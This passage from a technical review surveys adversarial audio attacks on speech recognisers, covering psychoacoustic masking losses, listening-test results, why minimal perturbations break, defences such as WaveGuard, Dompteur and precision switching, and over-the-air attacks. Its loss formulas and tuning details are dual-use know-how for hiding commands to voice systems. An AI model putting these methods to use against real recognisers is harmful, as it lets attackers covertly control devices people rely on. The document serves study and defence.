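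The length of the slices is another weakness. Each slice has 2,048 samples, which last 128 milliseconds at 16,000 samples per second. A shorter gap between two sounds never fills a whole slice, so the model may treat noise in the gap as hidden by the neighbouring sounds.

### Penalising only the audible part

Qin and colleagues put the threshold into the loss in place of the usual size term:

$$\ell(x,\delta,y) = \ell_{\text{net}}\left(f(x+\delta),\, y\right) + \alpha \cdot \ell_\theta(x,\delta), \qquad \ell_\theta(x,\delta) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \max\left(p_\delta(k) - \theta_x(k),\; 0\right)$$

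Here $y$ is the target phrase, $p_\delta(k)$ is the level of the perturbation at frequency $k$, $\theta_x(k)$ is the masking threshold of the original recording, and $K$ is the number of frequencies. The attack was on Lingvo, a recogniser not based on CTC, so $\ell_{\text{net}}$ is the cross-entropy loss used to train it.

The masking term is zero wherever the perturbation stays below the threshold. A 60 dB component at 1,000 Hz adds nothing to the loss if the speech has an 80 dB tone there. A 10 dB component at the same frequency in a long pause exceeds the threshold by about 7 dB, so the term penalises it. The squared norm would penalise the first component 100,000 times as much as the second, because it has 100,000 times the energy.

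Minimising this loss from the start proved difficult because a perturbation that fools the network may at first be very large, and it is hard to push all of it under the threshold without losing the target. The attack therefore runs in two stages.

In the first stage, $\alpha$ is zero and the program runs for 1,000 steps, working much like Carlini and Wagner's, with the same kind of shrinking bound. The second stage starts from the resulting small perturbation, removes the bound, and runs for another 4,000 steps with the masking term added in place of the size term.

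The weight $\alpha$ starts at 0.05 and adapts during the second stage. Every 20 steps, the program multiplies it by 1.2 if the recogniser outputs the target, and every 50 steps it multiplies it by 0.8 if the recogniser does not. With these numbers, $\alpha$ keeps rising as long as the attack succeeds more than about a third of the time. Because $\alpha$ adapts, the attack doesn't need a separate run for each weight.

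In the program, the group replaced the formula's decibel values with energies because the logarithms made the gradients unstable. This gives more weight to noise where the threshold is high. Suppose the noise is 10 dB too loud in two places, one with a threshold of 60 dB and one with a threshold of 10 dB. In decibels, both get the same penalty. In energies, the first gets a penalty 100,000 times as large, so reducing faint noise in the quiet parts of a recording barely lowers the total.

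### How well the masked clips passed

Qin and colleagues attacked 1,000 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, using target sentences about as long as the originals. Lingvo transcribed every altered clip as its target sentence, but it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without error.

For the listening tests, the group picked 100 of these clips at random and also ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on them with the same targets. Each participant took one of three tests, with 20 tasks:

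| Result | Unaltered clip | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Masked attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Chose the original as more natural than this clip | – | 82% | 66% |
| Judged the clip identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |

The masked clips did much better on every question. In a direct comparison, people preferred them to Carlini and Wagner's clips 83% of the time.

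In the first row, the difference between 23% and 19% is not statistically significant, but this does not show that the masked clips sound clean. If about 26 people took this test and their answers were split evenly among the three kinds of clip, the margin of error on the difference would be about nine percentage points.

The other two rows show that the masking was not perfect. If people guess whenever they hear no difference, then choosing the original 66% of the time means that they heard a difference in about a third of the comparisons. The same calculation gives about two thirds for Carlini and Wagner's clips. In the last row, people reported a difference between two copies of the same file 15% of the time, so the 24% for masked clips is only nine percentage points above the test's error rate.

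These conditions favoured the listeners. They could replay each clip, and they got about 3% better at spotting altered audio in the second half of the test. A person who hears a masked clip once would probably notice less.

The percentages also depend on what else people hear during a test. Qin and colleagues repeated the three tests with clips made to keep working after playback in a simulated room, which requires larger perturbations. Listeners heard noise in 100% of these clips when they were made without masking and in 83% when they were made with it. They heard noise in only 6% of the unaltered clips, down from 19% in the earlier tests. The group attributes this drop to obviously noisy clips making clean ones easier to recognise. If so, readers cannot assume that a figure like 23% would hold in a study with different clips.

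Masking also made these sturdier clips harder to tell from the originals on the other questions. With masking, people picked out the original 89% of the time, down from 97% without it, and judged the two versions different 71% of the time, down from 95%.

### Other ways to use masking

Schönherr and colleagues developed a masking attack at about the same time and published it in 2018 as *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*. They attacked the Kaldi toolkit, which combines a neural network with a hidden Markov model, an older statistical method for matching sounds to words. According to Szurley and Kolter, Schönherr's group took its model of hearing from the MPEG audio standard. Qin and colleagues thought the two recognisers were too different to compare the results directly, and suggested that readers listen to examples from both papers.

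Szurley and Kolter attacked DeepSpeech with a smoother penalty. They multiply the energy of the perturbation at each frequency $f$ by a weight that depends on the threshold $t(f)$ in decibels:

$$w(f) = 10^{-0.06\, t(f)}$$

The loss penalises noise about 4,000 times less where the threshold is 60 dB than where it is 0 dB. Unlike Qin's loss, it penalises all noise, so reducing a perturbation that is already inaudible still lowers the loss.

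They made DeepSpeech output "open the door" for each of 100 LibriSpeech clips, both with and without this penalty. The penalty lowered the average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, so the noise had 2.4 times as much energy. But the average PESQ score rose from 3.3 to 4.0. PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality) compares a clip with the original and predicts how people would rate it, up to a maximum of 4.5.

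Szurley and Kolter explain that an attack without the penalty spreads over the whole spectrum, while the penalty concentrates it at frequencies where the speech masks it. Increasing the penalty's weight brought the PESQ score close to the maximum before the attack began to fail. They consider it an advantage that PESQ needs no listeners. However, the penalty and the score both come from models of hearing, so a high score is weaker evidence than people's judgement.

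A genetic algorithm can also use masking by subtracting the penalty from the fitness. One such attack, with a weight that adapts during the search, succeeded on 38% of its targets and produced files that were 92.73% similar to the originals. If this similarity is a correlation, the SNR is about 8 dB, slightly worse than in Taori's attack. But correlation doesn't account for frequency, so the figure can't show whether masking made the noise harder to hear.

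### More noise that people notice less

Ettenhofer and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that a larger perturbation can be less audible. They attacked one recogniser with two versions of the same method, one penalising the Euclidean norm of the perturbation and the other penalising only the part above the masking threshold. They used 50 LibriSpeech clips and four target sentences, for 200 attacks with each version. They also made a variant of each version meant to survive playback through a loudspeaker.

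The 25 listeners answered several questions about the results and ranked the four attacks by quality, with 1 as the best:

| Penalty | Success rate | Mean SNR | Judged clean | Judged identical to the original | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm | 94.5% | 22.7 dB | 14% | 0% | 2.58 |
| Masking | 95.5% | 7.1 dB | 36% | 44% | 1.18 |
| Norm, sturdier variant | 71.5% | 15.6 dB | 2% | not tested | 3.68 |
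| Masking, sturdier variant | 76.5% | 3.6 dB | 6% | 0% | 2.56 |

The success rates in the first two rows are nearly equal, at 189 and 191 out of 200. The masked perturbations had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech, yet listeners clearly preferred them. Their average rank of 1.18 means they came first in at least 82% of the rankings.

The more robust variants show the same pattern. The masked one had an SNR 12 dB lower than its counterpart, but listeners ranked it more than one place higher. It tied with the ordinary norm attack, whose SNR was 19 dB higher. Ranking the four attacks by SNR would put the listeners' favourite third. The paper's abstract wrongly states that masking improved the SNR as well as the listeners' judgements.

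The study is small, and its participants were colleagues and friends of the researchers. They could listen wherever they liked, on a phone or a computer, with headphones or loudspeakers. Most of the questions used only two clips per attack, so the 44% is 22 of 50 answers. The online player also showed a small picture of each waveform. These pictures could have helped people spot the masked clips, which had the most added energy, so they probably didn't cause the preference for those clips.

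Listeners could also often tell a masked clip from the original. When they heard both, they correctly picked out the original 80% of the time, the same rate as with the norm attack. This is compatible with the 44% of answers that called the masked clip identical to the original. If the listeners who gave those answers had guessed and everyone else had chosen correctly, 78% of the choices would have been right. With the norm attack, everyone heard a difference, but a fifth of the choices were still wrong, perhaps because those listeners mistook the added noise for part of the original recording.

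Qin's masked clips did better, with 76% judged identical to the original. One possible reason is that Qin's program first finds a small perturbation and then reshapes it, while Ettenhofer's applies the masking penalty from the beginning. A perturbation that starts small may leave less noise above the threshold. But the two studies used different recognisers, target sentences and listeners, and Qin and colleagues do not report an SNR, so comparing the results can't show whether this is the reason.

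### Quality scores and listeners in 2026

Some recent attacks still rely on limiting noise energy. Nafez and colleagues keep the SNR at 27 dB or higher and describe their perturbations as nearly imperceptible. They used software to evaluate about four hours of altered Polish speech, which scored 0.97 out of 1 for intelligibility but only 3.0 on PESQ, a measure of speech quality. They attribute the lower score mainly to a steady hiss that continues in the pauses between words, where it may be faintly audible.

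This fits Szurley and Kolter's results. Their attack without masking scored 3.3 at a similar SNR of 27.9 dB, while their masked attack scored 4.0 with more noise. The recordings were different, so the exact gaps mean little, but an SNR of 27 dB doesn't guarantee clean sound.

Adding a masking term does not guarantee that the noise is inaudible either. In *DUAP*, Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026) use gradients rather than a genetic algorithm to prepare one fixed perturbation that garbles the transcript of any recording and also makes speaker-recognition software identify a chosen person. They make no queries during the attack. They add a masking penalty to the loss and credit it with hiding the noise.

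Their own test without the penalty suggests that it did almost nothing:

| Version | Speech-recognition attack success | SNR | Estimated quality (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With masking penalty | 85.6% | −6.96 dB | 1.632 |
| Without masking penalty | 86.0% | −7.04 dB | 1.625 |

At −7 dB, the noise has five times the energy of the speech, which is too much for any recording to mask. The masking threshold also changes with every word, but a fixed perturbation has to be the same for all recordings, so it cannot be matched to the sounds that would mask it. When Sun and colleagues gave the penalty more weight, the quality scores, which came from software rather than listeners, rose, but the attack on speech recognition became much less successful.

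*Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (Zhang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes an untargeted attack on the first stage of modern speech systems, which converts sound into the units that a language model processes. The attack uses a masking penalty, a penalty on the perturbation's norm and a limit on its largest change, and reaches an average SNR of 16 to 18 dB. On one set of English recordings, it raised the average word error rate of nine recognisers from 2.5% to 61.3%.

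Zhang and colleagues say they aim for harmlessness rather than true imperceptibility. They compare the noise to that of a typical café or street and consider it acceptable as long as people can still use the recording normally. Twenty listeners compared altered versions of four sentences with the originals and rated them from 0 to 5. The attack scored 4.32 for preserving the content but 3.01 for audio quality.

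The group treats a quality score above 3 as acceptable, a standard it takes from *SafeSpeech*. The clips' true average could be anywhere from 2.73 to 3.29 (95% confidence interval), so the test does not establish that they meet that standard. Two earlier attacks scored 2.67 and 2.63, with intervals that overlap this one.

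## Why small perturbations break easily, and what sturdier ones cost

An attacker who wants a quiet perturbation looks for the smallest one that works. Because it only just works, almost any further change to the recording can undo it. Carlini and Wagner found that adding random noise could stop their altered recordings from being transcribed as the target phrase, even when the noise was too weak to change the transcript of ordinary speech.

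### Just past the boundary

Take one slice of a recording in which the recogniser outputs an X and the attacker wants a D. Let $m$ be the lead of D over X in the network's scores. In the original recording D is behind, so $m = -L$ for some positive $L$. For small changes the lead varies roughly in proportion to the perturbation:

$$m(x+\delta) \approx -L + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the effect of sample $i$ on the lead. The decision boundary consists of the recordings for which the lead is exactly zero. The perturbation with the least energy follows $g$ and has norm $L/\|g\|_2$, which takes the recording to the boundary and no further. An optimiser that minimises size stops there, or very slightly beyond.

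Adding random noise changes the lead by a small amount that is as likely to be negative as positive. Since the lead was almost zero, D loses its lead in that slice about half of the time. If 20 slices of a phrase are this close to the boundary and the noise affects each independently, the whole phrase survives about once in a million attempts.

The original recording is much more robust to random noise. Noise with the same energy as the smallest perturbation typically changes the correct letter's lead, $L$, by only $L/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. For one second of audio, that is 1/126 of the lead. The perturbation is much more effective because all of its samples change the lead in the same direction, while the effects of random noise mostly cancel out.

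If the boundary really were as flat as this formula assumes, a sturdy perturbation would be cheap. Making it 2.4% larger, or 0.2 dB louder, would give D a lead three times as large as the typical change from such noise. Carlini and Wagner paid far more. They made recordings that kept their target transcript under random noise at −30 dB, about the same peak level as their average perturbation, and others that survived MP3 compression:

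| Recording has to survive | Increase in level | Increase in amplitude | Peak on a recording that peaks at 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 282 units |
| Random noise at −30 dB | about 10 dB | 3.2 times | about 890 units |
| MP3 compression | about 15 dB | 5.6 times | about 1,590 units |

The last column assumes that both increases apply to the average of −31 dB, which the paper does not state. The difference between 0.2 dB and 10 dB suggests that the flat picture explains why these perturbations break but badly underestimates how much louder they must be to become sturdier. This fits Carlini and Wagner's finding that the network's response is strongly non-linear.

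### Adding noise on purpose

A defender can use this fragility by adding noise to a recording before the recogniser processes it. Dong, Yan and Wang (2021) tested this on both kinds of attack from 2018 in *Adversarial example devastation and detection on speech recognition system*. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack against DeepSpeech on three speech datasets, and Alzantot's genetic algorithm against a Speech Commands classifier. They then added noise at strengths from 10 to 500, presumably in 16-bit units.

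In one example, DeepSpeech transcribed the altered recording as "this is an adversarial example". With noise added, it output "he had regark suting greacy watch water all yer", which is close but not identical to its transcript of the original.

Dong and colleagues measured how similar each recording's transcripts were before and after they added noise. At a noise strength of 50, the similarity was 0% for adversarial recordings from two of the collections and 12% for those from Common Voice. It was between 88.5% and 98.4% for clean recordings, so the noise also damaged some of their transcripts.

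The 0% similarity scores exaggerate how much the transcripts differ. The group's detection formula caps the number of edits at the length of the first transcript. If the similarity score uses the same cap, replacing a short target phrase with a long sentence easily gives 0%, even if the two texts share many letters.

The results on evolved examples are easier to read, because a single-word classifier is either right or wrong:

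| Noise strength | Attack success | Accuracy on unaltered clips |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 52.5% | 93.8% |
| 50 | 22.0% | 93.4% |
| 200 | 4.0% | 92.0% |
| 500 | 1.8% | 88.8% |

Alzantot's attack can change a sample by up to 255 units, yet noise of strength 10 undid more than a third of the successes. This is expected, since the search stops as soon as the target word becomes the top prediction. Rounding the clips to 8 bits worked about as well as the stronger noise, with 2.8% attack success and 92.0% accuracy. This is also expected, since rounding discards the low bits that the attack alters.

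The group also used noise to detect attacks, treating a recording as suspicious if its transcript changes too much when they add noise. They report detection rates of up to 94%, but they did not test an attacker who expects the noise. Carlini and Wagner's result suggests that such an attacker could often succeed with a perturbation about 10 dB louder.

### Comparing two transcripts

Hussain and colleagues built their detector, WaveGuard, on the same idea and did test it against attackers who knew about it. WaveGuard transcribes a recording twice, once as received and once after processing, and raises an alarm if too many characters differ. They tried five kinds of processing:

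- lowering the sampling rate and restoring it
- rounding each sample to 6 bits
- weakening the highest and lowest frequencies
- reducing the recording to a mel spectrogram, which keeps only the energy in bands modelled on hearing, and rebuilding the sound from that
- linear predictive coding (LPC), which describes speech with a simple model of the vocal tract and synthesises it again

The user still gets the transcript of the unprocessed recording, so the defence adds no errors to it. On clean speech, however, the defence raises some false alarms and adds time. The processing took between 0.001 and 0.78 seconds per recording, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech itself, but a system also has to run the second transcription.

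All five versions of the defence did well against attackers who ignored it. They classified 98.5% to 100% of recordings correctly in the test with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 99% to 100% with Qin's masked attack. With Qin's version for simulated rooms, they classified 95% to 100% correctly, so a perturbation that survives echoes does not necessarily survive other changes. An untargeted perturbation that garbles any recording was harder to detect, at 83% to 92%, because the garbled transcript changes less when the recording is processed.

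The five versions differed much more once the attacker took the processing into account. Hussain and colleagues scored the detector by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that it finds a random altered recording more suspicious than a random clean one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The table gives the average size of the perturbations that brought the score below 0.5:

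| Processing | Peak of the perturbation | Relative peak level |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 81 units | −45.3 dB |
| Filtering | 92 units | −44.1 dB |
| Rounding | 215 units | −36.7 dB |
| Lower sampling rate | 342 units | −32.7 dB |
| LPC | 2,167 units | −16.7 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 units | −15.1 dB |

The attacker had to increase the perturbation by about 1 dB to overcome filtering, but by about 30 dB to evade the mel spectrogram detector. With the perturbation's peak limited to 500 units, the mel detector still classified 95.5% of recordings correctly and the LPC detector 86%. Both detectors failed only against perturbations that were probably easy to hear.

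Making an ordinary perturbation louder does not have the same effect. Hussain and colleagues took perturbations made for an undefended DeepSpeech and scaled them to peaks of up to 8,000 units, more than half the peak of a typical recording in their test. The mel and LPC detectors still classified 97% to 99% of recordings correctly. Scaling moves the sound further in the direction that fools the recogniser on unprocessed audio, but that direction has little effect on the processed version. The attacker has to search for a perturbation that works on both, and this requirement accounts for the 30 dB.

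### Removing what people cannot hear

*Dompteur* describes a defence meant to make attacks audible rather than prevent them. Before the sound reaches the network, a filter removes everything below the masking threshold, along with frequencies below 200 Hz and above 7,000 Hz. The group trained a Kaldi recogniser from scratch on the filtered speech. A margin, $\Phi$, raises the threshold by a chosen number of decibels, so a large margin also removes sounds that people can hear.

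Ordinary Kaldi had a word error rate of 5.90% on clean speech. Removing only the high and low frequencies lowered the rate to 5.55%. Adding the masking filter raised it to 6.10% at a margin of zero and to 7.83% at 14 dB, about a third more errors than ordinary Kaldi.

The group then attacked 50 recordings with full knowledge of the defence, always using the target "send secret financial report". They kept the least noisy success for each recording:

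| System | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Defended, margin 0 dB | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Defended, margin 6 dB | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Defended, margin 9 dB | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Defended, margin 12 dB | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Defended, margin 14 dB | 0 of 50 | – |

According to the paper's introduction, the defence forces attackers to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. This is the difference between the first row and the 12 dB row, where the average comes from only two successful attacks. At a margin of zero, when the filter removes only what the hearing model treats as inaudible, every attack succeeded and the difference was 5.4 dB. Most of the protection therefore comes from filtering out sound that people can hear, which also raises the error rate on clean speech.

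Filtering by frequency alone protected much less. When the group narrowed the frequency range without the masking filter, the attacker put more of the perturbation into the remaining range. The segmental SNR stayed between 7.3 and 8.5 dB, although the narrowest ranges reduced the successes to 11 or 12 out of 20.

In the listening test, 355 people rated the sound quality of six versions of each clip on a scale from 0 to 100. The versions were the original, a deliberately noisy version, an attack on ordinary Kaldi with masking, and attacks on the defended system at margins of 0, 6 and 12 dB. The test used two clips each of speech, music and birdsong. The group concluded that listeners could easily tell attacks on the defended system from clean audio and from attacks on ordinary Kaldi.

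The version people heard explained 82% of the variation in their ratings of speech. That figure overstates the evidence for the defence, because the six versions include the clean original and the deliberately noisy clip, which listeners would rate very differently in any such test. The two speech clips were also presumably the only two for which the attack had worked at 12 dB.

### Changing the recogniser's arithmetic

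A defender can also slightly change the recogniser instead of the sound. *Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and Fischer, 2026) does this by varying the recogniser's numerical precision. Neural networks can calculate with 32-bit numbers (FP32) or in either of two 16-bit formats, FP16 and BF16, which round differently. Switching formats slightly changes every intermediate result. This rarely matters for clean speech, but it can push an adversarial recording back across a nearby decision boundary.

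They tested four types of recogniser: one trained with CTC on top of wav2vec 2.0, an older encoder-decoder design (seq2seq), a Transformer, and Whisper. They trained each type in all three formats, for twelve models in total. For every model, they altered 100 LibriSpeech recordings with Carlini and Wagner's attack and then with a masking attack that started from those results. The table shows how often the four FP32 models still output the exact target phrase when they ran in each format:

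| Recogniser | Attack | FP32 | FP16 | BF16 | Random format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTC | Size term | 100% | 72% | 17% | 61% |
| CTC | Masking | 100% | 64% | 16% | 61% |
| Seq2seq | Size term | 100% | 52% | 23% | 59% |
| Seq2seq | Masking | 100% | 42% | 21% | 52% |
| Transformer | Size term | 100% | 65% | 43% | 69% |
| Transformer | Masking | 100% | 93% | 71% | 87% |
| Whisper | Size term | 100% | 28% | 39% | 56% |
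| Whisper | Masking | 100% | 48% | 71% | 77% |

A random choice among three formats matches the attacker's format a third of the time, so it can hardly reduce the attack's success rate below 33%. The lowest rate was 34%, on the seq2seq model trained in FP16.

The masked perturbations were clearly sturdier on the Transformer and Whisper models in the table, but this may be because they were also louder, by 2.5 to 3.6 dB in segmental SNR. The attack with the louder perturbation was sturdier on ten of the twelve models, and on the other two the success rates differed by less than one percentage point. A few extra decibels therefore seem to matter more here than whether the perturbation follows the masking threshold.

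Pizarro and colleagues call the loss of accuracy on clean speech negligible. For ten of the twelve models, choosing the format at random changed the word error rate by a few hundredths of a percentage point. But for the seq2seq model trained in FP16, on which the defence worked best, the word error rate rose from 2.9% to 3.8%, and the share of sentences with at least one error rose from 32% to 41%.

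Comparing the transcripts from all three formats can also detect attacks, with an AUC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the CTC and seq2seq models, 0.75 to 0.78 on the Transformers and 0.77 to 0.86 on Whisper. DistriBlock, an earlier detector that uses the model's probabilities for each output token, did better on almost every model, with an AUC of 0.94 to 0.99, but the precision test needs only transcripts.

Attackers who prepared for all three formats succeeded every time. On German recordings from Common Voice, the detector's AUC fell to 0.47 or 0.48, no better than guessing. The perturbations were only 1 to 2.4 dB louder than those from the ordinary attack, a smaller increase than many other defences require.

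When Pizarro and colleagues combined the precision test with DistriBlock, attackers needed much louder noise to evade detection. They tried two combined detectors. The one that did better against ordinary attacks kept an AUC of 0.63 or 0.64 even when attackers prepared for it. The segmental SNR of those attacks fell to between 8.4 and 10.1 dB, from about 19 or 20 dB for the ordinary attack. Attackers reduced the other detector to chance, but only with an SNR between −0.5 and 3.6 dB. Pizarro and colleagues describe this noise as audible, which is very likely at such levels, though they did not run a listening test. They ran these attacks for only 1,000 steps, and a longer search might find quieter perturbations.

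### Playing the recording aloud

Playing the audio through the air is the hardest case because several changes happen at once. The loudspeaker and microphone alter the balance of frequencies, the room adds echoes and background noise, and the recogniser may cut the sound into slices at different points. Carlini and Wagner found that their 2018 recordings stopped working when played aloud, but expected later work to solve this, as it had for images.

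Later attacks worked through the air, but most were not quiet. Hussain and colleagues cite Devil's Whisper, a 2020 attack that hid commands in music and succeeded with 98% of its target commands on popular voice assistants. Its success still depended on the volume, the distance and the brand of loudspeaker. In tests with simulated rooms, most of Qin's listeners heard noise even with masking, and Ettenhofer's sturdier clips were noisier than the ordinary ones.

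*Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network*, from March 2026, measures how difficult it is to have both. Its loss adds a masking penalty to the CTC loss:

$$\ell(\delta) = \text{CTC-loss}(x+\delta,\, t) + \lambda \, \left\| \max\left(F(\delta) - M,\; 0\right) \right\|_2$$

$F(\delta)$ is the spectrum of the perturbation over time, and $M$ is the masking threshold of the original recording. As in Qin's loss, any part of the perturbation below the threshold adds nothing to the loss. The weight $\lambda$ starts at zero and rises by a fixed amount each time the attack produces the target phrase in every one of more than 700 simulated rooms. The search was meant to end at $\lambda$ = 1.

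The researcher played the results through a small portable loudspeaker and recorded them with a laptop's microphone, ten times for each version:

| Simulated during the search | $\lambda$ | Exact target | Word error rate against the target | Time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, devices and timing | 0 | 0 of 10 | 44% | 1 hour |
| Rooms, devices and timing | 0.15 | 4 of 10 | 9% | 11.5 hours |
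| Devices and timing only | 0.15 | 0 of 10 | 87% | 1.1 hours |
| Rooms and timing only | 0.15 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 8.2 hours |
| Rooms and devices only | 0.15 | 1 of 10 | 24% | 5 hours |

Simulating the rooms clearly mattered, because the transcripts were mostly wrong without it. The differences between one, two and four successes are too small to show which of the other two steps mattered more.

The researcher expected masking to weaken the attack and was surprised that it worked better at $\lambda$ = 0.15. Given the geometry at the start of this section, the longer search may be a simpler explanation. The version with $\lambda$ = 0 is the first perturbation that worked in every simulated room, so it had probably only just crossed the boundary. By $\lambda$ = 0.15, the search had run more than ten times as long and had repeatedly met the same condition while lowering the CTC loss. Running the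 search for 11.5 hours with $\lambda$ fixed at zero would show whether the masking penalty contributed anything, but the paper doesn't include this test.

The search never reached $\lambda$ = 1, because the number of steps grew exponentially and 10,000 of them took just over two days. The perturbation had become less noticeable by then, but it was still audible as noise. The paper reports no signal-to-noise ratio or listening test, so it doesn't show how much quieter the extra hours of searching made the perturbation.
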